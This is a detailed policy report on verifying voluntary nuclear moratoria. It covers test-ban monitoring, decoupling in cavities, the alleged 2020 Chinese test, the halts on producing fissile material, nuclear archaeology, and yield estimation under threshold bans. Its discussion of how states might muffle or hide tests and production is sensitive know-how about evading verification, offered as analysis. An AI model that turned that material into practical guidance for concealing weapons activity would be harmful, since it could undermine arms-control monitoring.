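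Chemical explosions in a Louisiana salt mine soon indicated that the physics was sound, but the predicted reduction was too high. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the American National Academy of Sciences found in 2012 that the largest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in a salt dome. The digging would also have been absurdly impractical at the top of Latter's range. Kitov puts the cavity for a one-kiloton test at about 20 metres in radius, and the volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, so 300 kilotons would need a hole nearly 270 metres across. Even if nobody dug one, opponents of a ban in Washington could now argue that no network would ever be good enough.

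Experts from both sides met again at the end of 1959 and failed to agree. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that the American pledge not to test would expire at the end of the year. He said the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union had already promised not to test again unless the Western powers did. The moratorium continued, although the United States was no longer pledged to observe it.

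France, which had made no promise to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Moscow complained that an American ally was testing on behalf of the whole Western alliance. Meanwhile, negotiators in Geneva argued over how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on Soviet soil each year. The West wanted about 20, and the Soviet Union offered three.

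Andrei Sakharov, then a leading Soviet weapons designer, recalled that Nikita Khrushchev told his bomb scientists on 10 July 1961 that nuclear tests would resume in the autumn. Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note of protest, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. At the end of August the Soviet government announced that it would test, blaming French nuclear tests and Western threats over Berlin. Testing resumed on 1 September, and by early November the Soviet Union had carried out nearly sixty tests, including the largest explosion ever made, at about 50 megatons.

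### Cheating or walking out?

Undetected cheating did not destroy the 1958–1961 moratorium. The catalogue of Soviet tests that Russia published in 1996 lists none between 3 November 1958 and 1 September 1961, and by 1996 the Russian authorities had little reason to hide one. The nearest thing to secret testing was a series of about 35 experiments that the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico began in January 1960 to find out whether a bomb might go off in an accident. In the largest, the chain reaction released less energy than half a kilogram of TNT, so no seismometer outside the site could have detected the experiments. Eisenhower had approved them on the grounds that anything so small was not a weapons test, and the laboratory did not publish an account until 1987.

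The Soviet Union instead prepared in secret and then withdrew openly. It is debatable whether this broke its promise, since France was a Western power and had tested four times. No country had pledged not to prepare for tests. If all 170 control posts had been built, they would have correctly reported no Soviet tests for nearly three years, and then on 1 September recorded an explosion that Moscow had already announced.

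A useful monitor would have watched the test sites for instrument bunkers, cables, new roads and arriving aircraft. The United States had some satellite photographs of Soviet territory from August 1960, but too few to follow a site week by week, and the Soviet announcement that testing would resume seems to have caught Washington by surprise. Later experience suggests watching for preparations only sometimes works. In 1995 American satellites spotted work at India's test site, diplomatic pressure followed, and India did not test. In 1998 Indian engineers worked mainly at night and put equipment back in place before the satellites passed, and the first explosion surprised the CIA.

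So the harmful delay in 1961 was in responding. The United States managed an underground test within two weeks, on 15 September, but it was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962, months after the Soviet series had ended. President Kennedy concluded that America should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium". But a notice period might have helped him, whereas inspectors investigating tremors would not have. Sixty days' notice, which Marlow promised its neighbours, would have obliged Khrushchev either to wait or to announce the tests a week before he told his own scientists. Keeping a test crew on standby would also have helped, although a rival could easily mistake that for preparing to cheat.

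### What the network can detect now

The current halts in nuclear testing began separately. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and declared a moratorium the next year, and the United States stopped in 1992. France suspended testing in 1992, announced in June 1995 that it would resume, conducted six tests in the Pacific, and ended testing permanently in January 1996. China conducted its last declared test that July. In September, the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would have made these promises legally binding.

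The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have only signed; India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed; and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The main nuclear powers therefore refrain from testing largely by choice, but a treaty organisation still monitors them.

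That organisation, known as the CTBTO, has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Their instruments include seismometers, radiation detectors, underwater microphones, and sensors for very low-pitched sound in the air. According to CTBTO (2026), the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the threshold the Geneva experts hoped for in 1958. An earlier statement by CTBTO (2026) says the network detected all six North Korean tests.

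The detection threshold is lower where earlier explosions have been recorded. Two explosions at the same spot leave very similar traces at a given station, so a computer can search new recordings for a match to an old trace, even one buried in noise. Kitov says this can lower the threshold by a factor of ten. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, of a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which suggests that at known test sites this method may reveal underground explosions of a few tonnes or less. Cheating at an old test site is therefore risky, but a new site would need tunnels and roads that satellites might photograph.

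Greater sensitivity also detects more harmless events. Kitov applied template matching to three days of recordings, 21 to 23 June 2020, from part of western China and its surroundings. The network's official bulletin listed one event for the same period and area. His search found 30, which analysts had yet to review. Twenty occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggested to him that most came from mines and other industry.

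Monitors also depend on the host state's cooperation. In a 2020 report, the US State Department said China was blocking the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors on its territory, according to PISM (2026), a Polish foreign policy institute.

### Why seismology cannot check "zero yield"

The nuclear powers' standard is far stricter than 500 tonnes. In a 2026 talk, *The CTBT at 30*, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball says that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each round of fission splits at least as many atoms as the last. Experiments in which the reaction dies away are allowed, even if they use plutonium and high explosive. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, object that the test-ban treaty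 contains no agreed definition and that the line is more political than technical. Kimball is right about the stated understanding, but the treaty's text does not include it.

The zero-yield rule concerns the chain reaction inside the plutonium, but a seismometer measures only how hard the ground shook. In an experiment that would barely break the rule, like those at Los Alamos in 1960, the conventional explosive that squeezes the plutonium can release much more energy than the chain reaction. A permitted experiment with slightly less plutonium would shake the ground just as hard, so no improvement in seismometers would distinguish the two.

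Telling them apart requires someone on site with radiation detectors. The treaty provides for short-notice inspections only once it is in force. Until then, the CTBTO has no right to carry one out, although it has the people and instruments to do so. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, with some playing the inspectors and others the inspected state. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, explained the exercise in a Kommersant interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

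### The allegations against Russia and China

In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had "probably" conducted low-yield tests. Russia denies this. The United States has not published a seismic record of any particular Russian explosion, so outsiders have little evidence for judging the claim. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) describes such suspicion as long-standing and mutual among Washington, Moscow and Beijing.

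The case against China is more specific. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had used decoupling to hide it, and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary, later said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which he placed at Lop Nur, China's test site. RCTWG (2026), a tsunami-preparedness group in California, reports that the station is more than 450 miles from the site and that China's last ten declared tests there had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. The weakest of those tests would therefore have moved the ground about 140 times as much as the 2020 event.

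Yeaw estimated the yield at 10 tonnes, SpaceWar reported. If the explosion was decoupled, the true yield could have been much larger, depending on the hole:

| Where the device explodes | Reduction in signal | Yield behind a 10-tonne signal |
|---|---|---|
| In close contact with rock | none | 10 tonnes |
| Long, tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tonnes |
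| Cavity in a salt dome | up to 70 times | up to 700 tonnes |

The factors for tunnels come from Kitov, and the others from the National Academy's report as Liang summarises it. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China tested there in granite and other rock. A nearby dried lake bed would not help decouple a test in a granite tunnel, so the third row probably gives the relevant upper range.

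China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. The independent evidence neither proves the charge nor rules it out. The CTBTO detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, with estimated positions about 60 kilometres from each other, and said it could not assess their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found stronger P waves than S waves, as an explosion would produce, but warned that earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. This is weak evidence of innocence, since Lop Nur is large and a careful cheat would leave little trace on the surface. According to VCDNP (2026), a disarmament centre in Vienna, Yeaw said the signal indicated a "single fire explosion".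 That would make a mine blast less likely, because mining crews usually set off charges in a series, but a single explosion doesn't readily account for two events. Yeaw would not tell NPR whether the United States had other intelligence (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

If the charge is true, a test went without public accusation for more than five years, and the second premise holds for small, muffled tests. If it is false, China has no good way to clear itself. Xenon from a 2020 test would have decayed long ago, so only drilling into the right piece of rock would settle the question, and no inspectorate has the right to drill. A false alarm is dangerous when a moratorium depends on what rivals do, as the American response has shown.

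How much the gap matters depends on what a state could gain by cheating. The National Academy concluded that tests under 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield bombs. Those between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help to improve weapon designs and prove compact ones. An experiment barely over the zero-yield line would be worth much less. The gain therefore shrinks along with the signal, and for the smallest tests it may be too small to tempt a state with a working arsenal. Decoupling breaks this pattern because it gives a useful test the signal of a much smaller one. Kitov says the network's threshold is too high to detect a weapon-sized explosion in a cavity. But the state would have to dig the cavity unnoticed, keep the gas in, and rely on a muffling factor that the National Academy thought hard to predict. It might risk this once or twice, but a long series, like the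 one in 1961, would be much harder to hide.

### Testing policy in late 2026

The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, but it no longer promises to refrain. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and named China, Russia and Pakistan as testers. The next day the United States cast the only vote against the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty, while 172 countries voted in favour, according to InDepthNews. Yeaw has explained "equal basis" as a response to what China and Russia have already done, but has not named a date or a yield. If that means matching a secret 10-tonne explosion, the American test could be just as small and as hard for other countries to identify.

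Russia has tied its conduct to America's. Its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in November 2026 that testing might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would respond (Moskva 24, *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире*, 2026). China has urged the five powers to renew their commitment to the moratorium.

Officials from all five nuclear-weapon states met in New York in the week of 5 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). In May, France, Britain and the United States had proposed discussions on ways to detect tests "of any yield". CNN reported that Washington and Beijing had discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites and that China had raised the idea, which senior Chinese officials denied. On 8 October, Yeaw told a UN audience that China had tested and that the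 treaty could not verify a zero-yield standard. In announcing the event, his mission had called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty".

Yeaw's claim goes too far, since the monitoring network would expose any ordinary test of military size within hours. Yeaw is right about the smallest tests, but site visits with radiation detectors are the obvious remedy and need not wait for the treaty. Rodgers and Bermudez also recommend such visits. If Washington insists on testing, they would prefer that the nuclear powers agree to allow very small explosions, perhaps below 500 tonnes, under open monitoring. The limit would then be close to what instruments can verify, but some nuclear tests would become respectable again.

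### Satellites and debris

Other countries could detect a breach of the American moratorium on anti-satellite tests without inspecting a launch site. In April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct *destructive* tests of missiles fired from the ground at satellites. When such a missile hits, it leaves fragments that can stay in orbit for years, where radars in several countries and private companies can track them. Russia's test of November 2021 produced more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. Analysts can trace the orbits of such pieces back to the time of the collision.

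Satellite operators also have reason to watch, because the fragments threaten everyone's spacecraft. In a commentary published with Bidgood and Revill's study, Sarah Erickson reports that 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed the commitment. In 2025 Italy proposed considering a legally binding version. However good verification may be, the major space powers have not reciprocated.

The American pledge is easy to check partly because it allows tests that make no debris. A state can still learn much of what it needs to know by firing an anti-satellite missile at an empty point in space or steering it narrowly past a satellite.

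## Showing that production of bomb material has stopped

Making bomb material is slower and harder to detect than testing a bomb, so a state that says it has stopped production will find that harder to prove than a halt in testing.

Bomb material is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU). Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. HEU comes from enrichment plants, which raise the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most power stations use fuel enriched to about 5 per cent, while bomb makers prefer about 90 per cent. Centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed, can enrich uranium to either level.

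### Who has stopped

Four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty have declared voluntary moratoria on producing material for nuclear weapons. The United States announced its halt in 1992. Russia agreed in 1994 to close the last three reactors making weapons plutonium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Agrees to Close Reactors, End Production of Plutonium*. The British government dates its moratorium to 1995 in a statement to Parliament, published in UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024). France announced a halt in 1996.

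Production often stopped well before or well after the announcement. *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent nuclear experts, and *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process* (Podvig, 2024) describe what each state has kept.

| State | End of production | Plants it still has |
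|---|---|---|
| United States | HEU for weapons in 1964; last plutonium reactors by 1989 | None that can make weapons material, but a pilot enrichment plant is planned |
| United Kingdom | HEU in 1962; moratorium from 1995 | A commercial enrichment plant |
| France | Plutonium in 1992; HEU in 1996 | Large civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants |
| Russia | HEU for weapons before 1989; last plutonium reactor in 2010 | Four enrichment plants and civilian reprocessing |

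China seems to have stopped too, but it resists making a pledge, according to IPFM. India makes plutonium for weapons, and Pakistan makes both plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Podvig estimates that Pakistan's four reactors at Khushab could add up to 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each. North Korea's programmes also appear to be active. IPFM's 2026 survey of stocks lists Israel as probably still producing plutonium, whereas Podvig thinks its Dimona reactor now runs to make tritium, a gas that boosts the yield of warheads. The reactor gives off heat in both cases, so heat alone can't show which material it is making.

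### Signs that a plant is running

A reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it sustains for a day. Making 8 kilograms therefore takes about 8,000 megawatt-days, or 160 days at full power for a 50-megawatt reactor. The heat usually goes into a river, the sea or a cooling tower, where infrared cameras on satellites can detect it. If the outlet stays as cold as its surroundings for months, the reactor is almost certainly off.

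Heat is less informative when reactors share an outlet. Zhang (2026) describes two Chinese reactors at Xiapu that discharge their cooling water at the same point. Thermal images from October 2026 are consistent with the second reactor having started, but the water temperature alone can't show which reactor is running.

Reprocessing takes much less heat, but cutting up and dissolving used fuel releases krypton-85, a gas as hard to trap as the xenon from underground tests. Its half-life of nearly eleven years leaves time to sample it, but also means that the air already contains a good deal of it from decades of civilian reprocessing. A sampler a short distance downwind could detect the krypton from a small plant against that background, but a sampler on another continent probably could not.

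Analysts also look for steam. In *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, Zhang (2026) concluded that a plant in Gansu province had begun work by mid-2025, based partly on satellite images from November 2024 and January 2026 that show plumes above the six chimneys of the site's boilers. Kobayashi, a researcher at the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, also treats regular steam since January 2026 as a sign that the plant is working. But Zhang warns that satellites may miss the plumes in warm weather. So although a plume is fair evidence of activity, its absence from an image taken in July does little to help a state prove that it has halted production.

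Enrichment is the hardest activity to observe. Making 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A modern centrifuge plant uses at most about 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit, so producing that amount over a year would take an average of less than 60 kilowatts, roughly a thousandth of the heat from the 50-megawatt reactor. An ordinary warehouse could use as much electricity, so a small hidden plant might escape notice unless someone reported it or a supplier's records revealed it.

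A known enrichment plant is also hard to check, because it looks the same from above whether it is making reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors can tell the difference by wiping surfaces inside the plant and measuring the enrichment of the particles they collect, but the state has to let them in. The IAEA normally doesn't inspect such plants in the nuclear powers, even where it has the option. The sceptic's second premise, that outsiders cannot see a breach in time, is therefore weak for reactors but strong for centrifuges.

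Outsiders mostly trust Russia's halt in HEU production for a different reason, the size of its existing stock. Patton and Podvig note that Russia still runs the plants that once made HEU for weapons, but argue that its military stock is large enough to give high confidence in its compliance. Podvig puts the HEU available for Russian weapons at 672 tonnes. At 25 kilograms a bomb, that is enough for nearly 27,000 bombs, several times the number of warheads Russia has. Russia has almost nothing to gain by secretly making more, so premise 1 fails here and premise 2 hardly matters. The argument doesn't apply to China, which has about 14 tonnes of HEU and 3 tonnes of military plutonium and has made no pledge.

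### What inspectors added in 1997

The three reactors that Russia agreed in 1994 to close also provided most of the heat and electricity for nearby Siberian cities, according to Bellona (2001), a Norwegian environmental group. Russia would not let the deal take effect until it had another source of energy. American officials estimated that the reactors could together make 1.5 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium a year. Because the reactors had to keep running, outsiders could not have checked a bare declaration that none of the plutonium was for weapons.

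The two governments therefore negotiated a second agreement and signed it in September 1997. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission* (1997) reproduces the White House summary. The agreement required all 14 American production reactors and the 10 that Russia had already closed to stay closed. Monitors from each country could seal the other's reactors and return to check the seals. Russia promised to convert its last three reactors by 2000 so that they stopped making weapon-grade plutonium. Until then it could keep producing plutonium but could not use it in weapons.

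To enforce that last rule, American monitors would check the tags and seals on containers in storage, then measure a random selection to confirm that the plutonium was weapon-grade and newly made. Without those measurements, Russia could have filled the store with old or inferior plutonium and sent the new material to its bomb factories. Plutonium accumulates americium as it ages, so monitors can estimate when a plant extracted it.

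The conversion never happened. The two governments eventually chose to replace the reactors with coal-fired plants, and Russia shut the last reactor in April 2010, more than nine years late. By then the agreement covered about 15 tonnes of plutonium, rather than the 4.5 to 9 tonnes that the White House had expected. A simple promise to stop by 2000 would have failed, but under this agreement monitors could check that the extra plutonium stayed in storage, so the delay did not have to lead to more bombs.

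Inspections can lapse as well. IPFM says the agreement apparently remained in force at the start of 2025, but doubts that the United States still carries out inspections. If they have stopped, verification of the 15 tonnes now depends mostly on Russia's word. The reactors are less of a worry, since satellites would probably detect the heat if one restarted.

### How much material was there to begin with?

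A halt in production caps a state's stockpile, but how much the halt matters depends on how much material the state already has. If nobody knows that amount, the state could also hide new material by claiming that it was made before the halt.

Even governments that have made bomb material don't know exactly how much they produced. UNIDIR's *Deferred Verification* (2017) compares the published American and British accounts with what the two governments measured. The United States had 95.4 tonnes of plutonium, 2.4 tonnes less than its records implied. The difference would be enough for 300 bombs, although most of it probably reflects poor early record-keeping and material lost in waste. Britain found 0.22 tonnes more highly enriched uranium (HEU) than its records showed. The United States also had to raise its figure for total HEU production from 994 to 1,045 tonnes after examining its records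 properly. At 40 kilograms a year, Pakistan's reactors would need 60 years to make the 2.4 tonnes of plutonium that the United States can't account for. So accounting alone would not expose a small secret plant in a country with a large old programme.

Russia has never published the size of its military stocks. *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reconstructs the plutonium total from what is known about the reactors' design and operating history. It then subtracts estimated losses in processing, nuclear tests and sunken submarines, which leaves 128 tonnes.

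Nuclear archaeology can test such an estimate against physical evidence. Many plutonium reactors contain graphite blocks that slow neutrons. Over the years, the neutrons convert some trace impurities in the graphite from one isotope to another. Scientists can measure the isotopes in samples from different parts of the reactor to calculate how many neutrons passed through, and therefore how much plutonium the reactor made in its lifetime. UNIDIR reports that the method works for graphite reactors and that researchers have studied ways to extend it to heavy-water reactors and an older type of enrichment plant.

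Even if nuclear archaeologists could measure Russia's plutonium production to within 2 per cent, the uncertainty on 128 tonnes would be about 2.6 tonnes, enough for more than 300 bombs. They also can't check how much plutonium a state used up in nuclear tests, or reopen every drum that it buried as waste.

The best precedents involve small programmes and willing governments. South Africa had produced about 990 kilograms of HEU and had dismantled its bombs before it accepted inspections in 1991. In 1993 the IAEA found that South Africa's declaration was consistent with production records, but only in 2010 did the agency conclude that nothing was undeclared. Canada had to account for less than 300 kilograms of plutonium. It handed over more than 300,000 pages of records, and the IAEA took about five years to reach the same conclusion. UNIDIR expects that verifying the largest programmes might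 take decades.

### Deferring the count

The nuclear powers won't let foreign inspectors weigh the plutonium in working warheads, because the amount would reveal how the weapons are designed. UNIDIR's study proposes deferred verification, which postpones the measurement until the state no longer needs the material.

The state divides its nuclear complex in two. Warheads, their components and other secret material go into a closed part, and everything else goes into an open part that inspectors can visit. The state declares exactly how much material the closed part contains, which it should be able to do because it knows the contents of each weapon, probably to the gram. From then on, nothing may enter the closed part. When the state retires a warhead, it converts the metal to a form that reveals no secrets, and inspectors measure the metal as it leaves the closed part.

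Suppose a state declares 40 tonnes of plutonium, and inspectors have measured 40 tonnes coming out of the closed part. If the state still has warheads, its declaration was false. If no warheads remain, inspectors can enter the closed part and confirm that it is empty.

UNIDIR seems too optimistic in arguing that a state would gain little by understating its stock, since inspectors would find the surplus in the end. A state could benefit from a hidden reserve for as long as it kept any weapons, which might be many decades. As UNIDIR acknowledges, a state would also have an incentive to move as much material as it could into the closed part before making its declaration.

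For a moratorium, the more immediate benefit is that the scheme allows no production plants in the closed part. Inspectors could then enter every declared enrichment plant, which would remove much of the uncertainty about centrifuges, although they would still have to search for hidden plants. The full scheme depends on a treaty, but a state could begin alone. For example, UNIDIR suggests that the United States publish a more exact figure for the 67.7 tonnes of plutonium it has reported in weapons and components.

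### How quickly could production restart?

A state can announce that it has stopped producing bomb material, shut down its plants, or dismantle them. Its choice affects its breakout time, and so whether rivals would have time to respond to a breach.

If enrichment plants are still running, a statement that production has stopped does almost nothing to delay a return to making bomb material. According to IPFM's *Countries*, all four Russian enrichment plants still operate, and in 2012 Russia resumed making HEU for research and breeder reactors. Zhang expects China's enrichment capacity to reach about 14.4 million separative work units a year by 2027, even without counting the newest plant. At that rate, supplying the 5,000 units needed for a bomb's worth of HEU would take about three hours. Reconnecting the centrifuges to reach weapon-grade would take longer, perhaps weeks, but that still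 leaves rivals very little time to organise a response.

A shutdown gives rivals more time if the plant is a reactor. Suppose the owner of the 50-megawatt reactor needs two months to restart it, 160 days to produce the plutonium, three months to let the fuel cool and one month to extract the metal. Breakout then takes a little over eleven months. Warm water appears after the first two months, and if analysts need another month to be sure what it means, rivals have about eight months left.

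Dismantling a plant delays any restart by the time needed to build a new one. Zhang's dates from satellite images give a rough idea of how long that takes. China built an enrichment plant at Lanzhou in about 16 months, while the second Xiapu reactor took nearly six years from the start of construction to its likely first operation. A simple plutonium reactor that generated no electricity would probably be faster to build, and so would a small centrifuge hall.

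France went furthest of the four, dismantling its military enrichment plant at Pierrelatte and its plutonium complex at Marcoule and inviting observers to see the work. This makes the halt in production hard to reverse, but France still runs large civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants, so verifying the halt also depends on the European inspectors who monitor them. The halt does not prevent France from building more weapons. IPFM reports that France has said it will use material from warheads it retired in the 1990s to make new warheads as necessary.

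Dismantling a reactor can also destroy evidence. Once a state has disposed of the reactor's graphite, nobody can use it to check how much plutonium the reactor made. A state that wants others to believe both that it has stopped production and that its declared stock is accurate should let scientists sample the graphite before dismantling the reactor.

### Proving it without a treaty

The French visits were an informal kind of demonstrative verification. Patton and Podvig propose a fuller version, in which the state makes a clearly defined commitment and publishes a detailed procedure for showing that it is complying. The procedure relies on tools anyone can use, such as commercial satellites, so that the evidence can withstand a challenge from a sceptical rival.

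Their most developed example concerns missile silos. A state with 300 silos promises to load no more than 100. It writes a secret list of 200 empty silos and publishes a scrambled code for each entry. The codes don't reveal which silos are listed, but if the state later changes an entry, it will no longer match its code. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery, determines which entry to check. The state identifies that silo and either opens the lid so satellites can see inside or broadcasts live video of the interior.

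If the state had secretly loaded 150 silos, 50 of the 200 entries would be false. Each draw would have a one-in-four chance of exposing it, and the chance of exposing it within four draws would be 68 per cent. The state could try to empty the chosen silo before the inspection, so Patton and Podvig propose selecting it only a day ahead. That margin looks thin, because they estimate that removing the warheads and then removing the missile would each take at least several hours.

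Patton and Podvig's case studies don't include production plants, but their approach could suit a closed reactor. The state could remove a section of the main cooling pipe and leave it in the open, where monthly satellite images could confirm that it was still there. Patton and Podvig propose something similar for warhead stores, using barriers with metal reflectors so that radar satellites can detect small movements. The approach suits a working enrichment plant much less well, because satellite images can't show how far the uranium inside has been enriched.

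Another limitation is that the state chooses what to show, so rivals may suspect that the real activity is elsewhere, or refuse to attend. In January 2019 Russia displayed a missile that the United States said violated the treaty on intermediate-range weapons, and Washington dismissed the display. Demonstrative verification is therefore most useful when rivals already know which object the commitment covers and where it is.

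### Moratoria in place of a treaty

In 1993, the UN General Assembly called for a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons, known as the fissile material cut-off treaty. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is supposed to negotiate it but has still not begun. One obstacle is disagreement over whether the treaty should cover existing stocks. Pakistan objects that a ban on new production alone would lock in India's larger supply.

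The moratoria avoid that argument because each state decides only for itself. They have lasted about three decades, and no public evidence shows that any of the four states has made new material for weapons in breach of its pledge. They also allow voluntary disclosures, such as the American and British accounts of their stocks. A treaty would not necessarily last longer. In 2010 Russia and the United States updated a binding agreement under which each would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016, and in October 2025 Vladimir Putin signed a law ending it (The Moscow Times, 2025).

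One argument against relying on moratoria is that the four states that have declared them have large stocks and little need for more, while the states still producing material for weapons have made no such promise. States can also stop voluntary reporting without explanation. China last reported its civilian plutonium to the IAEA in 2017, when it declared 40.9 kilograms. Zhang estimates that it may since have accumulated 4 to 5 tonnes, more than its entire military stock. This plutonium is reactor-grade, which is less suitable for bombs, and China may want it only for fuel, but other states have no right to demand an explanation. Podvig considers voluntary openness useful preparation for a treaty but says it cannot replace legal obligations.

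A treaty would help most by giving inspectors access to enrichment plants, where outside observation is weakest. But if China, India and Pakistan stayed out, inspectors would mainly visit states with the least reason to cheat. For now, moratoria are a reasonable substitute for a treaty only among states that already have more material than they need.

Even among the four, the scope of the pledges will soon cause a problem, because they cover only material for weapons. Britain wants to make its own HEU for submarine reactors, which use weapon-grade fuel, and in June 2026 the enrichment company Urenco announced that the government had formally asked for its help. The government says the plan is consistent with its moratorium. IPFM accepts that submarine fuel falls outside the pledge, but argues that Britain will have to prove that none of the uranium goes into warheads to keep its pledge credible.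 The United States will face the same problem once it makes new naval fuel. Both countries would need a way for inspectors to follow the uranium from the enrichment plant into a sealed reactor without learning how the reactor works, and both could start designing it before there is a treaty.

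## How measurable thresholds help and mislead verification

The pledges on bomb material set their limit at zero. Many other pledges allow an activity only up to a certain value on a scale, called the threshold. Marlow's threshold is ten living cells per litre of river water.

A numerical threshold lets everyone apply the same test. If Marlow's neighbours take a sample and count forty cells, the company can argue that they miscounted, which another laboratory can check, but it can't argue that forty isn't many. If Marlow had promised to drain its ponds when the strain became "a serious concern", it would have been free to decide what was serious. A number therefore weakens the sceptic's third premise, that the party judges its own condition, provided someone else can take the measurement.

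A measurable threshold works only if both sides agree on how to measure it. If Marlow counts cells near the surface and its neighbours count them on the riverbed, they will get different figures from the same river and suspect each other of lying. They also need to know the count's margin of error, or they can't tell a breach from a bad sample. The count has to track the danger, so ten cells per litre is a useful threshold only if rivers with fewer cells stay clear. It should also be hard to manipulate, or Marlow could flush the river with clean water before each sampling.

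### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it until 1990. Each said it would respect the limit from the end of March 1976, so for more than fourteen years the treaty worked much like a pair of self-imposed pledges. The limit was only loosely related to the danger, because it stopped full-power tests of the largest warheads but let weapon designers do most of their work at lower yields.

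Any seismic network could detect explosions of that size. Measuring them was harder, because seismologists can't observe yield from a distance. They measure magnitude, which rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in ground motion, and convert it to yield with a formula based on explosions of known size. The American seismologist John Murphy derived a standard formula for hard rock at the Nevada test site. In 1992 Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine used a different one for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk. With the yield Y in kilotons, the two are:

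Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

The formulas differ mainly because the upper mantle differs between the sites. Under Nevada it is hot and absorbs much of the energy in P waves. Under eastern Kazakhstan it is older and colder and absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a larger signal on distant seismometers.

Suppose the Soviet Union exploded exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, the most the treaty allowed. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An American analyst who had only the Nevada formula would subtract 3.92 from 6.08 and divide by 0.81, which gives 2.67. That is the logarithm of about 470, so the analyst would estimate the yield of a legal test at about 470 kilotons, roughly three times the limit.

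### "Likely violation"

American seismologists had suspected this problem since the 1970s. The government corrected for it, but many outside experts thought the correction was too small. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit, and it repeated the charge in later reports. In 1986 the CIA adopted a new method that lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about 20 per cent, according to The New York Times, but the administration did not withdraw the accusation.

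The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions, reached a different conclusion in 1988 by looking at the whole series of Soviet tests instead of the most suspicious ones. If a country keeps to a limit, its largest tests should bunch just below it, and measurement error should scatter some readings above it. The Soviet readings fitted that pattern. The Office concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit, and that the best estimate of that limit was consistent with 150 kilotons.

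The two governments could have settled the matter much earlier by exchanging data. A protocol to the treaty required each side to describe the geology of its test sites and to give the yields of two past explosions in each distinct area, which would have let the other side work out its own formula. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and the lack of this data was one reason the Reagan administration didn't want to ratify until it could verify the limit better.

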